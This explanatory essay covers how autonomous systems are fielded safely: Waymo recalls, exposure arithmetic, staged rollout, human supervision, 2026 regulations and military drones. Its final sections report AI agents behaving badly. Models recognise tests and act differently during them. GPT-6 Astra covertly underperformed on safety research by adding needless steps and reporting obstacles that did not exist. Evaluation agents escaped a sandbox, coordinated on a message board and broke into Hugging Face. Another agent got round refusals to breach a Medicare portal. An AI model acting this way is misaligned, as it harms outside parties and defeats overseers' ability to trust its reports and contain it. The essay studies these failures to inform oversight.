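Another recall filed on the same day shows that an old kind of mistake can return. In May a Waymo stopped correctly for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the software dropped the instruction to stop, and the car drove into the junction and hit another vehicle. Uber's software had likewise discarded data on Elaine Herzberg's earlier movements before the crash that killed her in 2018. The details of the two programs differ, and Waymo's engineers may well have studied Uber's crash, but the published report on it did not prevent a similar mistake at Waymo eight years later. Waymo completed the repair on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

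Waymo sometimes limits where its cars may go until it has a repair. In a May 2026 recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026), the company explained that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop. By 20 April it had restricted the cars in bad weather and updated their maps, while NHTSA described the permanent repair as "currently under development". In May it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. Such limits work only if the company knows in advance where the hazard will be, but floods, like emergency lane closures, often appear in places not marked on the maps.

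### Fewer crashes than human drivers

In November 2025, Waymo also claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later it claimed 95% fewer, along with 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

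Waymo calculates these figures itself. Its employees Kusano and colleagues describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They counted crashes involving a driverless Waymo, regardless of fault, and divided by the miles driven. For human drivers, they used police records from the same areas and adjusted for unreported minor injuries.

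This comparison has several weaknesses. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. If sober drivers in new cars have half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's 82% advantage over the average becomes a 64% advantage over them, which is smaller but still large. A driverless taxi has no driver to injure and is empty on the way to a pick-up, so the same collision may hurt fewer people. The 2025 paper covered only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways. Even a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths.

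The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the newspaper's own analysis of federal data found Waymo's crash rate per million miles to be falling. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025 because the company put more cars on the road. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes California had recorded by mid-November 2026. This count isn't evidence that Waymo is worse than its competitors, because it doesn't account for mileage and Waymo has by far the largest fleet.

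Autonomous cars can have a very low crash rate and still fail repeatedly around buses and construction zones. Human drivers cause most of their crashes in familiar ways, such as speeding, drinking or looking at a phone, and a machine that does none of these avoids most of those crashes. Its own unusual faults add little to the total as long as they are rare or seldom hurt anyone. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 18. If the cars also enter closed lanes 100 times over that distance, and one of those entries injures a worker, their total rises to 19 and their advantage over human drivers falls only from 82% to 81%.

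The average therefore can't show whether Waymo has corrected a particular fault or who bears the risk. Passengers and pedestrians in general may be much safer than before, while people who repair freeways at night face cars driving between cones into their lane, which human drivers seldom do. The 24 incidents in the table are also too few to show how dangerous such incidents are. Even if none had hurt anyone, the rule of three would still allow an injury in as many as one in eight. A regulator can accept Waymo's crash figures and still have good reason to close the freeways to its cars.

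Even before the repair, Waymo's cars may have been no worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses. From a one-day count by bus drivers, the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services estimated that motorists illegally passed stopped school buses about 43.5 million times in the 2022–23 school year, or roughly 14 times per million miles that Americans drive. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's two million miles a week would have passed about 27 buses a week. Reuters counts 25 documented violations by Waymo cars in the first inquiry, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. The comparison is rough, because Waymo also drove in cities where nobody was counting. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers commit this violation and still decided on a recall.

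### What the crash reports leave out

Much of what outsiders know about self-driving cars comes from a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. Companies must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. They must report the most serious crashes within five days and include less serious ones in a monthly report if the damage is large enough. These rules apply even if the company decides that the other driver caused the crash.

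These reports give investigators useful early information when a car has hit somebody. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported the crash and the child's minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had driven cautiously enough so close to a school at drop-off time.

The public version leaves gaps, though. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Austin in November 2025. It gives the time of day, the Waymo's speed and lane, and the pickup truck's position, but omits the day and all the street names. A researcher who wanted to compare the company's account with the police report would have trouble finding it. The order also doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so anyone calculating a crash rate has to get the mileage elsewhere, usually from the company.

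The largest gap is that the order does not require companies to report failures that don't cause a crash. None of the 12 citations for passing school buses or the 11 autumn incidents in closed lanes involved a collision. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus while students were getting off. It had no count of earlier cases, so it inferred from Waymo's mileage that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

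Recall filings also cover failures that hurt nobody, but a company files one only after deciding that it has a safety defect. Waymo finished fixing a fault in how its cars behaved around school buses three weeks before it described the fault to NHTSA in a formal filing, and in the meantime parents in Austin knew less about it than the company's engineers did.

Waymo can learn from harmless failures, as it did when its monitoring detected the first school-bus case. Regulators and competitors mostly hear about crashes. In the model, if one failure in 100 ends in a crash, someone who learns only from crashes needs a billion miles of driving to find the common faults that the company can find in 10 million.

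## Which fielding practices keep early errors small

Whoever fields an autonomous system can't know which faults are left in it. They can control how much the system does before those faults appear and how soon somebody stops it. Before anyone corrects a fault, it causes roughly this many failures:

failures ≈ 1 + *r* × *E* × *D*

Here *r* is the average number of failures the fault causes per mile, *E* is the fleet's exposure in miles per day, and *D* is the number of days from the first failure until somebody stops the system. The 1 is the first failure, which reveals the fault.

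Suppose a fault strikes once per million miles and each car drives 200 miles a day.

| Fleet | Miles per day | Average wait for the first failure | Further failures if stopping takes 10 days | Further failures if stopping takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cars | 10,000 | 100 days | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 500 cars | 100,000 | 10 days | 1 | 0.1 |
| 4,000 cars | 800,000 | 30 hours | 8 | 0.8 |

The small fleet does less harm, but the company takes longer to find the fault. The average wait is 1 / (*r* × *E*), so the number of further failures is the stopping time, *D*, divided by that wait. If the stopping time stays the same, a company that finds the fault twice as soon has twice as many further failures. It can find the fault sooner without having more failures only if it also stops the fleet faster. The fleet of 4,000 would do as little further harm as the fleet of 50 if the company could stop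 it within three hours.

Fifty cars would take 27 years on average to encounter a fault that occurs once per 100 million miles. Four thousand cars would take 125 days on average, and if stopping them took ten days, only 0.08 further failures would be expected in that time. A small fleet is therefore the right choice for finding common faults, but finding rare ones in a reasonable time requires a large fleet.

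The same arithmetic applies to weapons. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war, with about 60 Patriot batteries in the region. The batteries had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, so even if the mistake was extremely unlikely each time, it could still happen and kill somebody.

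The formula assumes that people recognise the first failure as a failure and that failures are spread evenly over time. But a snowstorm or power cut can trigger the same fault in hundreds of cars at once, before anyone has time to react. The formula also counts all failures equally, however severe, while some practices help mainly by making the first failure less harmful.

### A narrow operating domain

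The simplest way to make a failure less harmful is to limit where and how fast the system acts. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that an American pedestrian has about a 10% chance of dying when hit at 23 miles an hour and a 50% chance at 42. A speed limit can therefore make faults less harmful even when nobody has identified them.

The "kill boxes" that Lin and colleagues suggest for armed robots limit harm in the same way, because civilians have presumably fled these areas. An army's own troops would have to stay out or wear a sensor the robot can recognise. They also consider armed robot sentries on a guarded perimeter, where everyone knows the robot will treat trespassers as enemies and barriers keep children from wandering in. They compare the risk to that of guard dogs.

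A kill box is less useful as a training ground because the robot meets no civilians there. After a year, its makers would know a good deal about its engines, radios and aim, but almost nothing about whether it would mistake a civilian for a target, which is the error people fear most. Its record there would not justify using it in a town.

The zone may also contain civilians, because people who are old, ill or poor often stay near a front line. UN human rights monitors reported that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, and most of those drones had human pilots who could see where they were flying.

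A domain also needs limits that the system can detect. A map can keep a car out of a district, but not out of a lane that a road crew closed ten minutes ago, which is why Waymo's early restrictions on freeway driving failed.

### Enlarging the fleet in steps

In *staged fielding*, a company enlarges the fleet or the operating domain step by step, and each step depends on the record of the last. The exposure formula can tell it how large the steps may be. Suppose the company wants no unseen fault to cause more than 0.1 further failures on average, and needs ten days to stop. After *m* miles without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 / *m*, so:

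*E* ≤ 0.1 × *m* / (3 × 10) = *m* / 300

Each day the fleet may drive at most one three-hundredth of the distance it has already covered without a failure. Under this rule, growing from 50 cars to 4,000 takes about three and a half years. If the company can stop the fleet within a day, the limit rises to one-thirtieth of that distance, and the same growth takes just over four months. Investing in the ability to stop quickly can pay for itself, because it lets a cautious company grow about ten times faster.

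This is stricter than anything regulators require, and it works only while the software stays the same or the company can show that its earlier record still applies to the changed software.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage a fault can do, as an accident with ordinary software shows. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' computers at once and withdrew it after 78 minutes. By then, about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, according to Microsoft, and many needed manual repair. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases such updates in stages.

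But that fault struck within minutes on every machine that could run it, which made it easy for a staged release to catch. A fault that needs a rare trigger will usually go unnoticed in every early stage. A stage also does nothing if nobody reviews its results before starting the next one, or if managers have already promised customers a date.

### Running the system silently beside a human

A system can also make decisions in real conditions without carrying them out, so even an error that would have killed someone harms nobody. A person does the job as usual while the computer records what it would have done, and engineers study where the two differ.

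Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. *The Silent Trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. It had done well on past cases, but when the hospital ran it on new patients and hid its predictions from the doctors, its score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than tossing a coin. The new patients differed in age and in how often the blocked kidney was on each side, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the score rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. The program only gave advice, but the trial found a serious fault of the kind that appears when a system moves to a new setting, and it did so without harming any patients.

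The method works much better for single decisions than for long chains of them. If the silent program would have braked and the human driver didn't, engineers can see the difference at that instant. A second later, the car is somewhere the program would not have taken it, and nobody knows how a cyclist behind it would have reacted to the braking, so engineers have to simulate what would have happened next.

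They also have to sort the disagreements between program and driver. If the two disagree once every ten miles, a million miles produces 100,000 disagreements, and most will be harmless differences in driving style. But the silent record can at least show what a car would have done if its test driver had not stepped in.

### A human supervisor

Scharre describes three ways to combine a person with a machine. With a human *in the loop*, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human *on the loop*, it carries on unless somebody intervenes. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can see what it is doing in time to correct it. Test drivers and most crews of automatic air defences are on the loop, so they help only if they notice a failure and react in time.

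People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small jumps and occasionally made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

People are more likely to miss a machine's errors when its reliability is steady. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. Volunteers caught about four in five of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about one in three when it was steady, because they had stopped checking.

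Making people watch the road doesn't ensure that they will intervene when an automated car makes an error. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that steered itself almost perfectly round a test track for half an hour. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then the car headed for a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its lane. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking straight at it, because they expected the car to deal with it.

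John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, found the same weakness in a weapon. The army asked his laboratory to study the Patriot missile system after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traced the trouble to two decisions made years earlier. Developers had automated one function after another without working out what the crew would still have to do. The army had then assumed that an automatic weapon could be run by less skilled operators, and it trained them in set drills that didn't teach them to judge when the computer might be wrong.

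Hawley concluded that supervising an automatic weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that a crew without that expertise supervises in name only. He studied one weapon that had very few accidents, so his findings can't show how often supervision fails. But they agree with the experiments, and they explain why formally assigning a person to supervise a system may add very little safety.

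Human supervisors are most useful in the earliest stage, when failures are common enough to keep them alert. Suppose a car needs its driver to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and the alert driver misses 5% of these occasions. That gives one accident every 20,000 miles. Engineers then improve the car until it needs help only once every 100,000 miles, but the driver is now bored and misses half of these occasions, which gives one accident every 200,000 miles. Accidents are only ten times rarer, even though the car needs help 100 times less often.

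Companies can slow the decline in a safety driver's attention with shorter shifts, a second person in the car, or cameras that watch the driver's eyes. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one some months before its car killed Elaine Herzberg. Staged failures may help too. Airport scanners insert pictures of fake weapons into the images of real bags, which keeps screeners looking and lets managers measure how many they miss.

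Remote supervisors can advise many cars in turn, but not if the cars all need help at once. When much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached thousands of dark traffic lights, and some sent remote staff requests to confirm what the cars had detected. Waymo later explained that the requests had arrived faster than its staff could answer them, so cars stood waiting and held up traffic. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), California now requires remote drivers to have a permit of their own, while remote assistants, who advise the car without driving it, need only a driving licence.

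### Withdrawing a version quickly

The stopping time *D* is the time it takes to notice the failure, understand that it could happen again, decide to act and change the software. Changing the software takes minutes if it runs on the maker's own computers. The other steps often take weeks. Waymo, for example, needed eight weeks to go from its first known school-bus violation to a repair in every car.

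A company can save much of that time if it is willing to stop the system before it understands the fault. The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, illustrates why. In late July 2012 Knight installed new software on its trading servers but missed one of the eight. When the software went into use on 1 August, an old, disused program started on that server and began to send out unwanted orders. Knight's engineers guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old program on those as well. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. With a switch that cut off all trading, the engineers could have stopped the orders without first finding the cause.

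Stopping can be dangerous. A robotaxi that stops where it is may block an ambulance, and an air defence battery that shuts down leaves people under missile attack. Lin and colleagues add that a "kill switch" on a military robot gives the enemy something to capture or hack. A maker should therefore decide in advance what the system will do when it stops, and keep an earlier version that it can restore. Restoring that version won't remove a fault that has been there since the start.

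### An outside body that can stop use

A company that stops its fleet loses money every day the fleet is idle and publicly admits a fault. It usually sees the evidence first, but it also has the strongest reasons to interpret it optimistically. An outside body with the power to stop the system usually sees the evidence later but doesn't have that bias.

California used this power twice on Cruise. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the company halve its fleet to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night. Halving a fleet halves the further failures from every fault, including faults that nobody has found. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, 22 days after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street. Most of that delay occurred because officials did not at first know about the dragging.

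An outside body can therefore act only as quickly as reports reach it. It can also trust the company too much, as the US aviation regulator did after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX. The main protection against both problems is to decide in advance what the company must report and what evidence it must produce to keep the system in use.

### How three sets of rules build in stages

California, Britain and the United Nations adopted or put into force new rules for driverless vehicles in 2026. The rules phase in risk in very different ways.

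| | California | Britain | UN regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the rules in late 2026 | Adopted in April 2026 | Permits available since May 2026; the rest of the Act expected from late 2027 | Adopted in June 2026; expected in force in January 2027 |
| Main hurdle before driverless service | 50,000 test miles with a driver, 50,000 without, and a safety case | A national permit, with the consent of local taxi licensing authorities | Audited safety management, a safety case, and virtual, track and road tests |
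| When approval ends | When the state suspends or revokes it, or the company gives it up | After 12 to 18 months for the first pilots | No fixed trial period; the maker must keep monitoring |

California requires companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply to offer a service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage. Companies must also provide a safety case, which the department may ask outside experts to review. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, notes that the state must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", a term the rules don't define.

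The mileage is a weak test. Fifty cars driving 200 miles a day cover 50,000 miles in five days. Even if a company drove all 100,000 miles without a failure, it could claim only that failures occur less than once in 33,000 miles, whereas human drivers cause a reported injury about once in 1.3 million miles. This much driving will reveal a car that can't cope with ordinary traffic, but the safety case has to provide nearly all the rest of the argument that the car is safe.

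Later steps also need fresh approval. California DMV's rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, list seven changes for which a company must submit an updated safety case and, for an ordinary car, drive another 25,000 test miles. They include new areas, new types of road, different hours, a new model of car, and a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. The list doesn't include the number of cars or the software version. A company could therefore replace much of its driving software without this review, or go from 50 cars to 4,000, which would multiply the harm from an undiscovered fault by 80. The state's utilities commission regulates robotaxi services separately, but the main safety permit limits where and under what conditions cars drive far more tightly than how many cars drive.

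California is better equipped to act after something has gone wrong. The department can reduce a company's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a driver in the car, and it can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. It can also immediately suspend the permit of a company that has misrepresented safety information. If emergency officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to order its cars out. Covington adds that companies must now report miles driven, system failures and stranded vehicles as well as collisions. This fills some of the gaps in the federal crash reports. The Teamsters, a union that represents many lorry drivers, have threatened to challenge the rules in court.

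Britain relies more on time limits. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can get a permit to carry passengers without a driver before the full vehicle authorisation system begins. That system should be in force from late 2027 (Jones Day, *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads Operating Under the Self-Driving Pilot Scheme*, 2026). The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and none may exceed five years (Digital Policy Alert, *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*, 2026).

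Because British permits expire, a company has to make the case for continuing its service, whereas a Californian official who wants to end a service needs grounds to suspend or revoke the permit. But if the British company applies on time and officials are slow to decide, its permit stays valid until they do, up to the five-year limit. The British scheme also began in May without the civil penalties for breaking its rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026).

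If the service resembles a taxi, every licensing authority in its area must also consent, according to the UK government's guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). In London, that authority is Transport for London, which may consider more than crashes when it decides. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion, accessibility and access for emergency services among the possible criteria for consent.

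London's first robotaxis began carrying passengers in early September 2026, but nobody had yet used the licensing route for driverless cars. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that Uber and the British company Wayve instead licensed their cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, which must have a driver. The driver remains legally responsible for the journey, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Taxis Move One Step Closer In London*.

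The London service started with 15 cars. If each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would take about 11 months to meet a fault that strikes once per million miles. If stopping the fleet then took ten days, only 0.03 further failures would be expected. The small fleet therefore limits harm, but faults take longer to appear. The service also relies on supervisors whose job may soon become dull. *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (The Irish Times, 2026) describes a reporter's ride past Westminster Abbey and through construction zones while the driver's hands rested in his lap.

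The UN rules govern how vehicles are approved more than how a service grows. Countries adopted the same text under two treaties, from 1958 and 1998. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a maker must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and keep monitoring and reporting after launch. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on these duties than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs reproduces the minutes). That is sensible, since no fixed test could cover the faults at issue here, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

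A UN official expects the first global rules for self-driving cars to take effect in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), though UN News (2026) had reported that they would take effect about a month after the June vote. Under the 1958 treaty, once one member country approves a car, its maker can sell it in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada have joined only the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement.

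Mutual recognition saves makers from repeating the same tests, but it could undermine staged deployment, because one approval may admit a car to dozens of countries on evidence from a few cities. National traffic laws still determine where a car may drive without a person in charge, so any gradual expansion will depend on governments like Britain's or on the makers themselves.

### Weapons fielded under the pressure of war

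All these practices take time, and an army at war, or expecting one soon, is reluctant to wait. The US Navy wants swarms of drone boats that could help stop a Chinese attack on Taiwan. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of drones for the air and sea.

Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), reported by Reuters journalists, describes two tests that went wrong that summer. In July, a drone boat stalled off California, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat from a rival maker ran into it. A video described in The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) shows the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode up over the other. A few weeks before the collision, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while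 a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical attention.

One person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that steered them. The navy and the boats' makers declined to comment, so the public can't check this account. If it is right, the faults were in how parts built by different companies worked together, as they were with Patriot and the Tornado.

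The navy still took some precautions. It tested the boats away from the public and found faults before anyone took them into battle, and the Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. But the navy had largely given up on finishing tests before mass production. One maker, BlackSea, was already building dozens of boats a month, and the navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. Each boat built before the tests are finished is one more to repair, and gives officials one more reason to hope that the faults are minor. The crew of the support boat was also too close to a machine that could start moving by itself.

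Ukraine has far more reason to hurry, but it has mostly been less ambitious about autonomy. Reuters reports that its drone boats are mainly remote-controlled, cost about $250,000 each, compared with up to a few million dollars for an American one, and have effectively neutralised Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Each boat can make only one attack.

In the air, Ukraine has gone further because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS describes the usual solution, in which a pilot picks a target on the screen and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. She reports that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from people who make and use the drones, not from controlled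 tests, but even half the improvement would matter a great deal to an army short of drones and pilots.

Ukraine has dropped most of the long testing that peacetime armies require. Developers send early versions to units at the front and change them within weeks. In 2025 the government's defence technology agency, Brave1, also invited foreign companies to send their weapons for trial in combat. But a person still generally chooses the target, and each drone carries one small warhead and flies for minutes. In Scharre's terms, a single failure has low damage potential, though the pilot may be unable to call the drone back once the link is lost.

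This way of learning works well for faults that crews notice at once, such as vulnerability to jamming. American drones that had done well in tests at home soon got a poor reputation in Ukraine because jamming brought them down. Crews are much less likely to notice when a drone that has lost its link switches its target from a military lorry to a civilian one, because the wreck lies behind enemy lines and the last pictures may never arrive. The published figures cover hits and misses but not people hit by mistake, so a fault of that kind could last for the whole war without anyone on the Ukrainian side knowing about it.

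## Whether tests predict what AI agents do in use

An AI agent's errors can be harder to notice than a drone's, because an agent that breaks into the wrong computer may leave only a few lines in a log. An agent consists of a language model, a system trained to produce text, and a program that runs what the model writes as commands on a computer. The program gives the model the results and repeats this until the task is finished. An agent asked how much a country spends on medicines might search the web, download tables and write code to add them up, without a person approving any of these steps.

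An agent's operating domain is harder to limit than a car's because an agent can reach anything its computer can connect to, including through connections that its makers think they have closed or don't know about.

Every copy of an agent has the same faults, as does every car in a fleet, but there can be far more agents than cars. Waymo has fewer than 5,000 cars, while OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments in July 2026. Agents can also exchange messages, so one that finds a way to misbehave can pass it on to the others.

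An agent may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had similarly programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

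### How often models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case 83% of the time. The human judges scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

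A model's ability to recognise a test is a problem only if it changes what the model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model o3 not to act covertly, for example by withholding information from its user. Covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

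OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found that, when reasoning at length, the model showed signs of recognising that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its tests of Astra's behaviour can show. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more of these signs but did about as well on most of the tests, according to OpenAI documents that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. If the newer model recognised more of the tests, its similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour.

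The rule of three gives a rough estimate of how much weaker the evidence is. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use. If testers run it 3,000 times without a failure, only the runs in which it didn't recognise the test count as evidence.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Runs that count | Highest failure rate in use that the tests can't rule out |
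|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 41% | 1,770 | 1 in 590 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |

If a model recognises 41% of tests, testers could make up the loss by running 1.7 times as many, but at 99% they would need 100 times as many. They also have to know the percentage, which is difficult because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

Testing on real work avoids some of this trouble. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and that the model set off about half as many serious warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is fairly good evidence about coding at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about other work.

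OpenAI's researchers still noticed a fault during use that the company's monitors had mostly missed. When Astra worked on AI safety research, it added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI built a test for the fault, using matched coding tasks, only after the researchers had noticed it. Astra met about 16% of the hidden criteria when the task description mentioned AI capabilities, but only about 10% when it mentioned safety research. Mowshowitz reproduces these figures in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, along with a comment by Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, that there is no evidence the model did this strategically. The model may have treated the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

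### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and use a security flaw in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without safeguards that it uses in its products. It expected each agent to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer that could get software packages from an internal service but not reach the internet.

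The agents found a way out through that service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

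The trouble began with tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking another company because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answer, which OpenAI's version didn't do. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to agents looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

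Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, although they wrote in their reasoning that it was unethical and outside their task. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. Because agents can influence one another, it is misleading to treat each run as an independent trial. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a one-in-1,000 chance of attacking an outside company, about one would do so on average. If they could communicate, one agent's discovery could lead hundreds of others to join in.

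OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who later handle the July outage don't learn what this means |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual network activity | On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that the test need not stop |
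| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the package service fail | OpenAI repairs the service and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it | OpenAI doesn't yet know that its own agents are responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert flags activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI starts to stop the tests and connects them with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved some of that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

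The test was also a poor guide to how OpenAI's products behave. When the company later gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, its tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. Tests without safeguards can show what a model is capable of, but they expose outsiders to a more dangerous version than any customer receives.

Outsiders have been able to check only part of OpenAI's account. Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days at the company and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review, which left out the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

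### The Medicare portal, June 2026

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and had asked it to research medical spending, expecting it to look up public figures. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when websites refused the agent some of the information, it got round the refusal. It read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

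Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from government emails. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs that it began because of Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for tips from the public, and government staff saw the message about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

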